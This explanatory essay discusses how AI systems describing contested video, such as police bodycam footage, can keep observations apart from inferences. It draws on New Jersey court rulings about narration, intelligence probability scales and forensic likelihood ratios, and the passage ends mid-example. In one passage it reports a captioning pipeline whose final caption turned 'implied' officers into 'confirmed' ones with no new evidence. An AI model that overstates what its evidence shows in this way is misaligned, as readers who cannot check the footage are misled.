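# How an AI describing contested events should separate observation from inference

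## What separates an observation from an inference in a description of a recording

AI models that accept video can write an account of a recording in less time than a person needs to watch it, and people now ask for such accounts when the recording shows something in dispute, such as an arrest, a crash, a shooting or an argument in a shop. Such an account is a narration, a description of what a recording contains by someone or something that was not present at the event. Some sentences in a narration describe what can be seen or heard in the recording. Others state inferences about who a person was, what he wanted or what caused what. The two look alike on the page, so a reader who has not seen the recording cannot tell them apart. The difference matters most for a contested event, one whose facts are reasonably disputed by people with a stake in them.

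### Who asks for a narration

Police forces ask AI to describe recordings because they have more footage than they can watch. *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain's 2026 study of video AI on British police footage, describes London's year-long trial of body-worn cameras, in which 814 officers made 48,281 recordings totalling some 12,212 hours. The officers reported that prosecutors and secondary investigators often could not view them. *What AI means for the future of policing* (Axios, January 2026) describes San Francisco officers piloting a tool that drafts reports from camera audio, and twelve agencies trying software that searches jail calls, interviews and footage for detectives.

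Courts may read these accounts even if they didn't ask for them. Mustafa and Husain say an unsupported sentence could end up in documents such as prosecution case summaries and misconduct records. News outlets released 24 of the 27 recordings in their study, and a reporter on deadline has much the same reason as a detective to want a summary. Members of the public take their questions to general chatbots. When Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several of these about fake content and false claims circulating online, they gave it misinformation, even on subjects Full Fact had already written about. Blind people, unlike these other users, cannot check a description by looking at the recording.

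### How a model turns a recording into sentences

A video-language model is a text-generating model with a component for video attached. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. An encoder *E* turns the frames *x* into numerical features, and a connector *P* converts those features into a sequence of video tokens, *z* = *P*(*E*(*x*)), that the language model can process alongside words. Compressing the video into fewer tokens takes less computation but loses detail, and heavy compression can remove brief events and small objects.

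The frames a model receives are a small sample of the recording. Google's Gemini models take one frame a second by default, according to Google's documentation. Each frame uses 66 tokens in low resolution or 258 otherwise, and each second of sound uses 32. A 40-second clip therefore reaches the model as 40 still pictures and roughly 4,000 tokens at the low setting, while a camera running at 30 frames a second would have recorded 1,200 pictures. Google warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate. A hand going to a waistband moves fast and anything it holds is small, so the sampled frames may not show either clearly.

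An AI may receive sound as audio or as a transcript, and a transcript of speech may leave out a bang. Gupta, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *BodyCam-VQA*, a captioning system from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the camera maker Axon, gave their model the video and the transcript separately. They had trouble establishing who was speaking, because the officer wearing the camera is never in the picture and a voice from off camera could be the officer's or a colleague's.

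The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the request, the video tokens, the words already written and patterns learned in training, including how written accounts of police encounters usually run. Nothing in this procedure ties a phrase to a frame. "He reaches for a gun" could come from the picture, from a shouted word in the transcript, or from how often that phrase follows "his hand went to his waist" in other people's prose, and the wording would not show which. The request also matters because "why did the officer shoot?" presupposes that an officer shot. Asking for restraint only partly helps. *IF-VidCap* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested about 20 models and found that their captions kept to limits on format more reliably than to limits on content.

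Some newer systems keep a partial record of what their descriptions are based on. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, developed with members of the Rochester police in New York State, that processes footage in 30-second windows of picture and sound and must run the model on a window again before citing it. Google offers an "agentic" mode in which the model chooses what to load, and the response lists a step for each load. Both make a description easier to trace than plain text does, but a list of what the model loaded doesn't show which second of the recording supports each phrase.

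### The ladder from a movement to a motive

An observation is a statement about a recording that anyone can check by looking at or listening to a named moment of it. An inference goes beyond what can be seen or heard in the recording. In *Language in Thought and Action* (1949), the linguist S. I. Hayakawa asked students to write reports, by which he meant verifiable statements free of inference, approval and disapproval. He defined an inference as "a statement about the unknown made on the basis of the known". For example, "He was angry" is an inference from the report that he pounded the table, swore and threw a telephone directory at his stenographer. Hayakawa thought this inference fairly safe, but said that one should still remember it was an inference.

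Between a plain observation and a bold inference there are steps. Take four descriptions of the same second of video:

1. "His hand moves to his waist."
2. "He reaches for something."
3. "He reaches for a gun."
4. "He meant to shoot."

The opening sentence describes a change of position, which a viewer can confirm by stepping through the frames. "Reaches for something" adds a goal, though the movement would look the same if the man were hitching up his trousers. "A gun" adds an object that no frame shows. "Meant to shoot" adds an intention to do something that does not happen on the recording, and even a man who draws a gun may be about to throw it down.

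Each step includes the one before it, so it can't be more probable. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is an 80% chance he was reaching for something, a 60% chance that it was a gun if he was, and a 50% chance that he meant to fire it if it was. The bottom sentence is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%, likely to be true, even though each step was at least as likely as not given the one before. This is easy to miss in fluent prose, where "he went for his gun, intending to shoot" reads as one event.

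Psychologists have found a similar gradient in how much words interpret what they describe. In *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons*, Semin and Fiedler (1988) sorted words for describing people into four levels: descriptive action verbs ("talk", "kick"), interpretive action verbs ("help", "attack"), state verbs ("like", "hate") and adjectives ("brutal"). They classed a verb as descriptive if all its instances share a physical feature, so "kick" qualifies because it always involves a foot, while "attack" doesn't because no bodily movement is common to all attacks. Sentences became harder to verify and easier to dispute from the first level to the last. The study used sentences about people rather than footage, so it is better evidence about vocabulary than about video. Semin and Fiedler also acknowledged that interpretiveness is a matter of degree and that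 many descriptive verbs involve some interpretation.

If the difference is a matter of degree, dividing claims into two classes requires a test that doesn't depend on vocabulary. Wu and colleagues treat a video as a partial and lossy trace of the world, so different states of the world can produce the same footage. This suggests a test. Assuming nobody faked the recording, a claim is an observation if it is true in every scenario that could have produced exactly that recording, and an inference if it is true in only some, however likely it may be. The same words can therefore change class with the footage: "he is holding a gun" may be an observation in daylight at two metres and an inference at night at twenty. They can also change class within a recording. Mustafa and Husain had a label for a victim whom officers mistake for a suspect, and their annotators could apply it only from the moment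 the footage showed or stated the mistake. Before then, they could treat the scene only as a restraint.

### An invented clip and its claims

The example from here on is an invented 40-second clip, recorded at night by an officer's body camera. A man turns from a car. His right hand goes to his waist. An officer shouts "gun!", two bangs follow, and the man falls. A few seconds later a dark object is visible on the ground. No frame shows who fired, and none shows anything in the man's hand. Even this outline contains a small inference, because the shout comes from off camera and a listener infers from the circumstances that the voice is an officer's.

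A model that narrates the clip might make any of these eleven claims.

| Claim | Class | Basis, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The man turns from the car | Observation | Picture, 0:18 |
| His right hand goes to his waist | Observation | Picture, 0:20 |
| A voice shouts "gun!" | Observation | Sound, 0:21 |
| Two bangs follow | Observation | Sound, 0:22 and 0:23 |
| The man falls | Observation | Picture, 0:24 |
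| A dark object is on the ground | Observation | Picture, 0:31 |
| The object is a gun he was carrying | Inference: out of view | No frame shows him holding it, or shows what it is |
| An officer fired | Inference: identity | The shooter is never in the picture |
| The shots made him fall | Inference: cause | The order is perceptible, the connection is not |
| He meant to shoot | Inference: intent | The recording contains no direct sign of his purpose |
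| He assaulted an officer | Inference: legal character | Needs facts about his mind, and a rule of law |

The third row is the easiest to misuse. The recording establishes that someone shouted the word, and the word is evidence about what that person believed. A description is faithful if the recording supports it, and the shout supports nothing beyond those two points. As Mustafa and Husain put it, an event with support is faithful to the record and not necessarily to what happened. Even researchers can confuse the two. In a case study of another night-time clip, Gupta and colleagues praise one caption for including "the fact that a weapon was recovered", but the clip's only evidence of this was an officer's voice announcing it. Another caption in the same comparison noted that the weapon "remains unseen".

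A person who can pause the recording can observe the hand movement in the second row, but a model that receives one frame a second may have only a frame with the hand at the man's side and another with it at his waist. The model must then infer the movement between them. The definition of an observation therefore refers to what the recording contains, regardless of how much of it a given system received.

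The five inferences fail for different reasons, and evidence that would settle one may leave the others open. A second camera could show who fired, a search of the ground could identify the object, and a post-mortem might establish why the man fell. Intent, which is usually what the people involved are arguing about, would remain open after all three. Mustafa and Husain instructed the general-purpose models in their study not to infer "intent, guilt, legality, identity" or mental state, and to name people only by role. That list omits cause, and their hybrid pipeline includes a component, NarrativeBridge, designed to describe why events occur as well as in what order.

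Legal character is the hardest inference to keep out of a description, because many ordinary English words imply it. Hayakawa's example was "lied", which combines an inference (the speaker knew otherwise) with a judgment (the speaker did wrong). "Assault" works the same way. As an offence, it generally depends on a state of mind and the absence of a lawful excuse, neither of which a camera records. Mustafa and Husain told their annotators that labels describe "what happens, not motive, emotion or lawfulness", yet one of their event types is "assault on officers", which they explain as an attack on an officer during the encounter. They plainly intend the everyday sense, but a prosecutor who finds the label in a case file may well read it in the legal sense.

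Sorting claims one by one into observations and inferences misses the inferences that readers draw from the choice of details. In *Language in Thought and Action*, Hayakawa describes the same man twice, once by his grimy face and torn shoes and once by his clear eyes, his book and his terrier, without stating a judgment in either version. Similarly, a narration of the clip could include the hand, the shout and the dark object but omit that no frame shows a weapon in the man's hand. Every statement in it would be an observation, but most readers would still believe that the man was armed.

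### Four answers and two kinds of error

There are four main proposals for how a model should handle the claims in the lower half of the table. It could leave them out and report only what is perceptible: the hand, the shout, the bangs and the fall. It could include them with a degree of confidence, as in "he was probably reaching for a weapon". It could attach a source to every claim, so that the gun is mentioned only as something a voice shouted at 0:21. Or it could decline to narrate and direct the person to the footage. This last proposal is close to what the chief executive of Longeye, which makes the detectives' search software, advised in Axios, which was to use the chatbot to find the moment that matters and then take that moment to court.

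These proposals deal with one kind of error better than another. If the man is holding a phone and the model describes a gun, it has made a perception error. If no frame shows what is in his hand and the model still writes "the video shows him drawing a gun", it has made a marking error, because it presents a guess as something seen. This is an error even if investigators later find that he had a gun. The usual term for unsupported content, "hallucination", covers both errors. So does Mustafa and Husain's measure of unsupported events, which also counts cases where the footage is too unclear to decide.

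Gupta and colleagues give an example of each. One of their captions gets the siding of a house wrong, which is a failure of perception. In another clip, sounds and brief glimpses "imply" several officers in an intermediate answer and "confirm" them in the final caption. The language model that wrote the final caption worked from a summary and a set of questions and answers, without the video, so the claim grew stronger with no new evidence. More accurate perception would not have prevented that. Rules about marking inferences do little when a model mistakes a phone for a gun, because even a model restricted to observations will report the gun as an observation. A time stamp helps somewhat because it directs a reader to the right frame, and a confidence figure helps if it falls when the picture is poor.

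## The case for reporting only what can be seen and heard

The simplest of the four proposals is that a model should describe only what a viewer could see or hear. Courts face a close human equivalent when prosecutors ask a police officer who was nowhere near an event to narrate a recording of it for the jury, and a judge must decide how much the officer may say. New Jersey's courts addressed this question in several cases between 2021 and 2026. Their rulings apply to human witnesses (proposed federal Rule 707 would deal with machine-generated evidence), but a model could easily write the sentences in dispute: "he had a gun in his waistband", "he turned towards the officer", "it was the same car".

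### What someone who only watched the video can know

The rules of evidence limit a witness to what he knows through his own senses (Rule 602). A witness who is not testifying as an expert may give an opinion only if it is rationally based on what he perceived and helps the jury to understand his testimony or decide a fact in issue (Rule 701). A judge may exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice, of confusing or misleading the jury, or of wasting its time substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof (Rule 403).

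A witness who narrates a video fits these rules awkwardly, because he saw only the recording and not the event. Chief Justice Rabner (2023), in *State v. Watson*, found courts divided on whether watching a recording counts as personal knowledge. Courts in Mississippi and the District of Columbia had rejected narration by witnesses who were not present at the event. A federal appeals court had accepted it from one officer who had watched a recording more than 100 times and another who had watched each of several videos about fifty times. Writing for a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court, Rabner partly agreed with the federal court. He wrote that careful, repeated viewing gives a witness knowledge of what the video depicts, but not first-hand knowledge of the event.

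The narrator must also help the jury. The recording that the officer watched 100 times showed a demonstration of more than 200 people that turned violent, and no juror could have followed everyone at once. Rabner thought a narrator could also help with long footage, grainy footage whose content nobody reasonably disputes, or a short clip containing a detail that is easy to miss. If a video is clear and easy to follow, jurors may not need one. An AI narrator is worth having in roughly the same cases. But a model that processes one frame per second in a single pass has done much less than the officers who satisfied the courts, and it could miss the details that justify having a narrator.

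### Fifty-seven seconds in a bank

The video in the Watson case shows a man in a baseball cap robbing a bank in North Brunswick in January 2017. He puts a note on the counter, takes $5,772 and leaves within 57 seconds. At trial, the lead detective, Sergeant Frank Vitelli, narrated the footage for the jury. He described the robber taking off a glove, holding the note down with two fingers and opening the outer door with his left elbow. He added that "the suspect was very careful" and was trying not to leave evidence.

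Rabner set four limits on narration by someone who has only watched a recording:

1. The narrator may not give a running commentary. Lawyers must ask focused questions that call for specific answers.
2. He may describe what appears on the recording but may not give opinions about it. The court wanted "objective, factual comments, but not subjective interpretations".
3. He may not give his view on any fact that the parties reasonably dispute. The word "reasonably" stops a party from disputing everything in bad faith.
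4. He may not comment on the basis of inferences or deductions, including any drawn from other evidence. Lawyers can argue those in their closing speeches.

The ban on inferences is stricter than ordinary lay opinion law, which lets witnesses draw some. The lower court had treated inference as one of six factors to weigh, and Rabner declined to adopt that approach.

In his examples, a narrator may say that the robber opened the door with his elbow, if nobody reasonably disputes it, but not that he did so to avoid leaving fingerprints. In a drink-driving case, the narrator may say that a bartender served a customer with a thick beard at 11:15, 11:45 and 12:20, but not that the customer had been drinking heavily for an hour and a half, which adds the inferences that he drank what he was served and that it was a lot. The narrator may point out a distinctive shirt that appears in different frames,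 but may not say "that's the same blue car" if the parties dispute whose car it is.

The court criticized the prosecutor for beginning with "What do you see?" Rabner said that this question "misses the mark" because it invites a play-by-play. People ask chatbots almost exactly the same question and get a play-by-play. A focused question, such as whether anything is visible in the man's right hand at 0:20, gives a model less room to add things. But a focused question can also contain an assumption, and a chatbot user has no opposing lawyer to object to it, as there would be in court.

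Rabner's other criticism was of Vitelli's hedges, "it appears the suspect removes the glove" and "it looks like he's using his elbow". They sounded to him like opinion, though he allowed that they might just be the sergeant's way of talking. On this approach, a hedge is a sign that a claim may not belong in the description, and adding one does not make a doubtful claim acceptable. That seems right for "he appears to be reaching for a gun", where the doubt is about something not in the picture. It is less convincing for the glove, because if the picture is blurred, "it appears" may be the honest way to report it, and dropping the words would overstate what the footage shows. Jurors can look for themselves and correct a narrator who is too definite.

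The court reversed Watson's conviction because of how a bank teller identified him in court. It criticised the narration as guidance for a retrial, so the case does not show that the narration alone would have overturned the verdict.

### A bulge, a white blip and a pair of sneakers

The case closest to the invented clip is *State v. Andre Higgs* (Pierre-Louis, 2023), which concerned a murder trial. Dashcam footage showed a bulge at the defendant's waistband, and a detective who had watched it testified that the bulge appeared to be a firearm, relying on his 27 years in law enforcement. The court ruled that he should not have given that testimony. As *State v. Dante C. Allen* (Patterson, 2023) later summarised the decision, the detective had no familiarity with the defendant or the gun, and the jurors could have gone through the video frame by frame and judged for themselves.

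If most of the waistband bulges the detective had seen turned out to be guns, that is some reason to think this one was too. But that evidence comes from other encounters. A model trained on many accounts of police encounters has similar background knowledge, and reporting only what can be seen and heard means leaving that knowledge out of the description, even when it would improve the guess.

The Allen case depended on the choice of verbs. Dante Allen ran from a police officer in Asbury Park in 2015, and a handgun he was holding went off. The officer said Allen had turned and fired at him. Allen said he had been trying to throw the gun onto a roof when it went off by accident. Two surveillance cameras recorded the chase without sound. A detective who had not been there told the jury that a "white blip" on the screen was "the defendant firing the handgun", and that another frame showed him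 "turning towards the officer", though the detective himself said the officer was out of the frame at that point.

Patterson held that the detective should not have made these remarks. She wrote that it would have been proper to say that the video showed the discharge of a weapon at a particular location.

This suggests that a narrator should prefer wording that both sides could accept. "The gun discharged" is compatible with an accident and with attempted murder, while "he fired" tends to favour the prosecution. Even the acceptable wording involves some inference, however. A white blip on a silent video shows only a flash, from which the viewer infers "the discharge of a weapon". That inference was harmless because Allen agreed that his gun had gone off.

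The court also let the detective explain how he had used the flashes to decide where to look for shell casings. An inference can be an acceptable reason to search somewhere even if it would not be acceptable as a finding about what someone did. A model could make the same distinction by giving its best guess when an investigator asks where to look, and reporting what the footage contains when asked what happened.

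All seven justices agreed that the remarks about turning and firing were improper, but they split four to three on whether the error was harmless. The majority thought it was, because the other evidence against Allen was strong enough. Pierre-Louis, dissenting, pointed out that the video was dark and grainy, and that the lead detective had put his "thumb on the scale" on the one question the jury had to decide.

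A label for a person can imply a conclusion, just as a verb can. In *State v. Amrit Singh* (Fernandez-Vina, 2021), a robbery case, the court found that a detective was wrong to call the man on the video "the defendant" twice, because the term implied that the robber was the man on trial. He should have used a neutral term such as "the suspect" or "a person". "A person" is the safer choice for a model, because a model should not suspect anyone. The majority did let the detective say that the robber's sneakers were similar to Singh's, because he had seen Singh's sneakers at the arrest and never claimed that the two pairs were the same. Three dissenting justices thought the jury could compare the shoes without him.

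Fernandez-Vina also quoted an older New Jersey ruling on how a police officer should describe a suspected drug deal. The officer may say that a man reached into a bag, handed someone an item and accepted money for it, but may not describe this as a drug transaction. This is good advice for a model too, because a label such as "drug deal", "assault" or "attempted escape" hides the actions from which the writer inferred it.

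### One car on several cameras

The most detailed application of the four limits is a trial judge's order in *State of New Jersey v. Paul J. Caneiro* (2025), a Superior Court of New Jersey case about the killing of four members of a family in November 2018. The prosecution alleged that home security cameras had recorded the defendant's car going from his house to the victims' house and back, and it wanted three investigators to narrate the footage. The judge went through the recordings one at a time and decided what each investigator could say.

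| Camera | What the narrator may say | What he may not say |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Tilton Drive, two cameras | Lights flicker down the street at 2:07 a.m.; a vehicle passes from one view into the next, and it is the same vehicle | Whether its taillights match a particular make |
| 308 Green Grove Road, clear side view | The vehicle's silhouette, the layout of its lights, a dark area on a lighter surface | Make and model; that the vehicle at 4:08 a.m. is the one from 2:07 a.m. |
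| 85 Willow Brook Road | A "light-colored vehicle" with visible taillights | That it resembles a vehicle in another clip |
| 44 Willow Brook Road, poor picture | A passing vehicle has lights at the front and rear | How many lights |
| 27 Tilton Drive, garage | Someone is in the lower part of the picture, with an outline of arms and legs | Who it is, or what the person is wearing |
| 15 Willow Brook Road, garage | A silhouette enters and leaves; there is a sound at a given moment | What the figure is walking towards, or what made the sound |

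The judge allowed the narrator to say that "the same vehicle" had passed from one camera to another where the cameras were next to each other or their views overlapped, and both sides accepted this. The narrator could not say so where the cameras were far apart or hours had passed. Strictly, both statements are inferences, since no frame shows that the two cars are the same. But a second car has practically no opportunity to take the first one's place when the views overlap, whereas it has plenty during a two-hour gap. The statement about overlapping views therefore comes close to passing the test for an observation, which is that it must be true in every scenario that could have produced the recording.

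The order also shows a way to handle doubt without hedging. As the picture gets worse, the permitted description gets less specific. The witness can describe a silhouette and body style from a good side view, only a "light-colored vehicle" from a worse one, and only some lights from the worst. He cannot name the car's colour, but he can point to lighter and darker areas on it. A hedged description might have been "probably a white Porsche". The judge's version is less informative, but it is unlikely to be wrong, and anyone can check it. A model could likewise choose the most specific wording that the picture supports.

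Even this order isn't perfectly strict. The judge writes that a vehicle "appears to slow down", the sort of language Rabner had faulted Vitelli for using. The judge also allows one witness to point out a pattern of moving lights together with "the factual conclusions that follow", which sounds very much like permission to infer. If a judge lets such phrases through in a 22-page statement of reasons on this one subject, a model will too.

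### The invented clip, rewritten

A model that narrated the invented clip without any of these limits might write this:

> The suspect turns from his vehicle and reaches for a gun in his waistband. An officer warns his colleagues and fires twice, hitting the suspect, whose weapon drops to the ground.

Under the New Jersey limits it would have to write something more like this:

> At 0:18 a man turns from a car. At 0:20 his right hand goes to his waist. At 0:21 a voice shouts "gun!" Two bangs sound, at 0:22 and 0:23. The man falls at 0:24. At 0:31 a dark object is visible on the ground.

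The rewritten version is only a little longer, but it omits much of what the original claimed. It drops "his vehicle" because nothing in the clip shows who owns the car, and it drops the gun in the waistband because of the bulge ruling. "Warns his colleagues" becomes a shout, because the recording captures the word but not the reason for it. The hit becomes a fall, and the weapon becomes an object. A reader with the footage could confirm the remaining claims in about a minute.

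The right word depends on what the parties dispute. "Bangs" could be "shots" if nobody disputes that someone fired a gun, as nobody did in Allen's case. Under the Caneiro order, the narrator of the garage footage could not identify a sound at all and could only ask the jury to listen. A user who uploads a video rarely explains what is disputed, so the sensible default for a model asked about the clip is to assume that somebody disputes who fired, what the object is and what the man intended.

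The sentence about the hand is the most difficult one. Suppose the man's family say that he was raising his hands and that the camera angle is misleading. If that is a reasonable reading of the footage, the limit on disputed facts rules out the sentence, even though it describes only a movement. Rabner said that a witness may not testify that a video shows an act when the other side reasonably contends that it does not. Sabatino (2026) notes that appellate judges may also disagree strongly about what a recording shows. *Scott v. Harris*, the US Supreme Court's car-chase case, is a well-known example.

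The New Jersey limits combine two tests, whether a viewer could perceive the thing and whether anyone reasonably disputes it, so they differ from a rule of reporting only observations. They allow some inferences. For example, the narrator may say that the bartender served "the defendant" if nobody disputes the customer's identity. They also exclude observations that are reasonably disputed, which for a contested event are likely to be the ones people most want to know about.

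### A reader who has only the text

A court can leave these gaps because the jurors fill them. They watch the video themselves, lawyers on each side argue for the inferences they favour, and Rabner wanted judges to tell jurors that they may reject the narrator's account altogether. Someone reading an AI's summary of a clip may have none of this help. A supervisor with forty reports to sign is unlikely to open the footage, and a blind person has only the summary to rely on.

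In *State of New Jersey v. Cowan Rainey* (2026), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reviewed a robbery conviction in which the jury never saw the key video. A patrolman had watched a shop's surveillance footage of a car park on the night of the crime. The staff did not know how to copy it, so he photographed a few frames with his body camera, and the State never obtained the recording. At the trial he described it from memory. Some of his language was careful, as when he said that a man had turned and pointed "an unknown object" at the victim.

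The judges ordered a new trial for two reasons. The first was the best evidence rule, under which a party who wants to prove what a recording shows must normally produce it, unless it has been lost without bad faith or cannot be obtained. The second was the limits from the Watson case, which they thought applied with more force when the jury could not watch the recording, because the danger of a narrator taking over the jury's job was "increased exponentially". They excluded the patrolman's opinions and even testimony they called "purely factual", such as his statement that the man had got into the victim's car. Rainey denied getting into the car. The decision is unpublished and does not bind other courts, but its facts are closer to those of an AI summary than the facts of the earlier cases are.

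The trial shows why the judges were worried. The prosecutor described the three men involved in the deal as drug buyers and sellers with criminal records, and urged the jury to rely on the patrolman's account of the video. He also said Rainey had lied about going into the shop, because "It's not on the footage". The jurors could not check what the cameras covered, or whether the patrolman had left it out of his account. During their deliberations they asked to hear his testimony again. The patrolman had also said that a third man never got out of the car. When the defence produced one of his own still photographs, which showed someone in a dark jacket standing beside the car, he said he believed this was one of the other two men.

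A plain description can also be wrong, and readers who have only the text can't tell. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division cited a Florida case in which a shop manager testified that a video showed a customer opening DVD boxes and putting the discs in his pocket. The manager was describing visible movements, but when the Florida appeal judges watched the recording, they thought it came closer to the defence's version, in which the man took DVDs off the shelf, looked at them and put them back. The jury did eventually see the video, but the judges still reversed the conviction because the manager's description may have predisposed jurors to see a theft. A person who reads an AI's summary before watching the footage is in much the same position.

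The legal precedent therefore supports the first proposal less than it seems to. It supports restraint from a narrator when the audience is also watching. When the audience cannot watch, courts prefer to have the recording produced. If a recording exists, a model can help by giving the time of each event and, if the software allows, attaching the relevant few seconds.

Some of the limits make little sense when the reader cannot use the footage. Rabner objected to running commentary partly because the jury could follow the bank video on its own, but a blind user needs that commentary. Pointing to a sound without describing it would be useless to anyone reading a transcript. The ban on unsupported inferences still makes sense, because these readers are the least able to notice one. But if the model removes every inference, readers have to draw their own from less information than the model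 had. Courts solve this problem by leaving inferences to the lawyers. A model could do something similar by finishing the description first and then, if the user asks, separately setting out the arguments for each reading.

### True details that suggest a conclusion

A narrator who reports only observations can still mislead by choosing which ones to include. Vitelli's narration of the bank robbery mentioned the glove coming off, the two fingers on the note and the elbow on the outer door, which together suggest a man who is careful about fingerprints. But the same video shows him putting his bare left hand on the handles of both inner doors on his way out. An equally accurate narration that mentioned the handles but not the elbow would have suggested a careless robber.

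Rabner did not object to the selection. He thought it proper to draw the jury's attention to the elbow, which they might otherwise have missed, and said that such a comment "sets the stage" for them to reach their own conclusion. The prosecution may therefore choose an observation because of the inference jurors are likely to draw from it, provided its witness doesn't state that inference. There are other safeguards against a misleading selection. Defence lawyers could have asked Vitelli about the bare hands or called their own investigator to point them out. Each side must give the other a written summary of its proposed narration before trial, and a judge can use Rule 403 to exclude testimony likely to mislead.

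A chatbot has no opponent to supply the other side's observations, so it would have to supply them itself. The rewritten description of the invented clip contains no inference, but its details still suggest that the man was armed. A narrator working for the man's family could select different details, also without inference: the first bang comes one second after the shout, no frame shows anything in the man's hand, and the object comes into view seven seconds after he falls. These details suggest that somebody fired too soon at an unarmed man.

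The obvious remedy is to require the model to report, for each conclusion a reader is likely to draw, both the moments that support it and the moments that count against it. This would improve the rewritten description considerably and add perhaps two sentences. But the model could not avoid inference altogether, because it would have to infer what might have happened in order to choose what to report, even if it left those inferences out of the text. To know that the empty hand matters, it has to have considered the possibility that the man was drawing a gun.

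The most useful balancing details are often statements about what the recording does not show, and these are harder to get right. A model can report "His right hand goes to his waist" from one clear moment of video, but it has to check every frame before reporting "No frame shows anything in his hand." A model that received 40 frames out of 1,200 cannot truthfully make the second statement. It can accurately say that nothing was visible in his hand in the frames it processed, but a reader who doesn't know about frame sampling may take that to mean the hand was empty.

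## The case for stating conclusions with a degree of confidence

A description that reports only what can be seen or heard can leave a reader believing something the model thinks is unlikely. The rewritten account of the invented clip still suggests the man was armed. If the model has reason to think the dark object was more likely a phone, its careful wording has misled the reader, and one more sentence would have prevented this. This is the reason for the proposal that a model should state its conclusions and its confidence in them.

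### What readers lose without the conclusion

Some inferences are so safe that leaving them out is strange. If a description of a clip reads "Two bangs sound. The man falls," a reader might wonder whether he tripped or dived for cover, while anyone watching would think at once that somebody had shot him. If a description of a crash video reads "the light is red at 0:04 and the car's front wheels cross the white line at 0:05," the reader has to work out that the driver ran a red light, and a tired claims handler may not do so.

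A reader who can't watch the footage also has less evidence than the model, which has processed how the man fell, the lighting and the size of the object next to his shoe. The text includes only a small part of this.

Audio describers face this problem when they describe films, plays and television programmes for blind people, usually in the gaps between lines of dialogue. Their traditional rule is to say only what is visible, so they would say that a woman twists her ring and looks at the door, but not that she is nervous. This lets blind people draw their own conclusions, as the rest of the audience does. Critics of the rule, some of them blind, reply that the rest of the audience has far more to go on. Sighted people take in the woman's face, shoulders, hands and breathing together, while the describer has time to mention only two of these, and a listener may not be able to tell from those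 two that she is nervous. "She waits nervously" is shorter and closer to what the sighted audience experienced.

The argument is weaker for contested footage. A film's director intended the woman to look nervous, so there is a right answer, and a describer who gets it wrong spoils a scene. No director planned the movements of the man in the clip, and a describer who wrongly says he reached for a gun may help to excuse the person who shot him. Blind users therefore have a strong claim to hear the model's conclusions and an equally strong claim to know which sentences are conclusions. Unlike a cinema audience, they can also ask what a conclusion is based on.

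### How intelligence analysts mark a judgment

Intelligence analysts write for officials who usually cannot examine the raw material but still need a conclusion. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), requires American analysts to clearly separate the underlying information from both their assumptions (suppositions that frame or support an argument) and their judgments (the conclusions they draw). When an argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. For the clip, one such assumption is that the dark object came from the man. It could have been lying on the road before he arrived, in which case it matters much less whether it is a gun.

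Analysts express probabilities on a fixed scale of seven steps: "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%), "very likely" (80–95%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). A second set of terms, running from "remote" to "nearly certain", covers the same ranges, and the directive discourages analysts from mixing the two sets.

Analysts separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that estimate, which depends on factors such as the amount and quality of the material. An analyst can say with high confidence that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a 50% chance that a blurred shape is a gun may only mean that the analyst has no idea. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers could confuse the two.

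A model that labels a claim "high confidence" should explain why. Leaving out the explanation repeats a mistake intelligence analysts have made. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which was badly wrong, was one of those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well analysts expressed uncertainty, and a 2007 intelligence directive told analysts to explain the basis for their confidence.

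The directive differs most from the New Jersey limits in its guidance for analysts who are unsure. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence wants analysts to give every useful judgment, and not to avoid the hard ones for fear of being wrong. The CIA's Sherman Kent had taken the same view in *Words of Estimative Probability*, where he discussed estimating whether the Soviets would launch an attack. He noted that the answer might be a fact the analysts knew very imperfectly, or might be unknowable because the Soviets had not yet decided. In both cases he thought analysts had a duty to decide how likely an attack was and find words that conveyed exactly that.

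Kent's distinction applies to the clip too. The object's identity is a knowable fact, but the man's intention may be unknowable if he had not decided himself. Kent would have wanted an estimate of both, but a model can say much less about the man's intention, and being wrong about it does more harm. The directive does not cover purely law enforcement information. Its readers are officials who see the same seven phrases every week, whereas most people who upload a video to a chatbot have never seen the scale.

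### How forensic scientists leave the conclusion to others

Forensic scientists have a more restrained method. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), a European network of nearly sixty laboratories has been moving to a common approach based on hypotheses and likelihood ratios, which the Dutch institute itself adopted in 2010. The scientist takes two competing accounts, typically the prosecution's and the defence's, and asks how probable the findings would be under each. The likelihood ratio is one probability divided by the other:

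LR = P(findings if account A is true) ÷ P(findings if account B is true)

A ratio of 1 means the findings are equally probable under both accounts, so they don't help to decide between them. A ratio of 100 means the findings are a hundred times more probable under account A than under the other. Scientists usually describe the ratio in words, saying the findings are "much more probable" under one account than the other.

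The ratio measures what ENFSI's guideline (2024) calls the strength of the findings, not the probability that either account is true. In training slides from NIST, the American standards institute, the expert likewise assesses the value of the findings without giving an opinion on the competing accounts. It is the court's job to combine the ratio with everything else in the case and reach a conclusion.

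This falls between the New Jersey limits and the intelligence directive. The scientist interprets the evidence, which the New Jersey court would not let a narrator do, but leaves the final judgment to someone else, which the directive does not let an analyst do.

### A gun or a phone

The dark object at 0:31 shows how these parts combine, using invented figures. Suppose it can only be a gun or a phone. Before considering what it looks like, the model gives the gun a 25% chance and the phone 75%. Statisticians call this starting estimate the prior. Suppose also that a gun is twice as likely as a phone to show up as a dark shape, because some phones have pale cases or lit screens.

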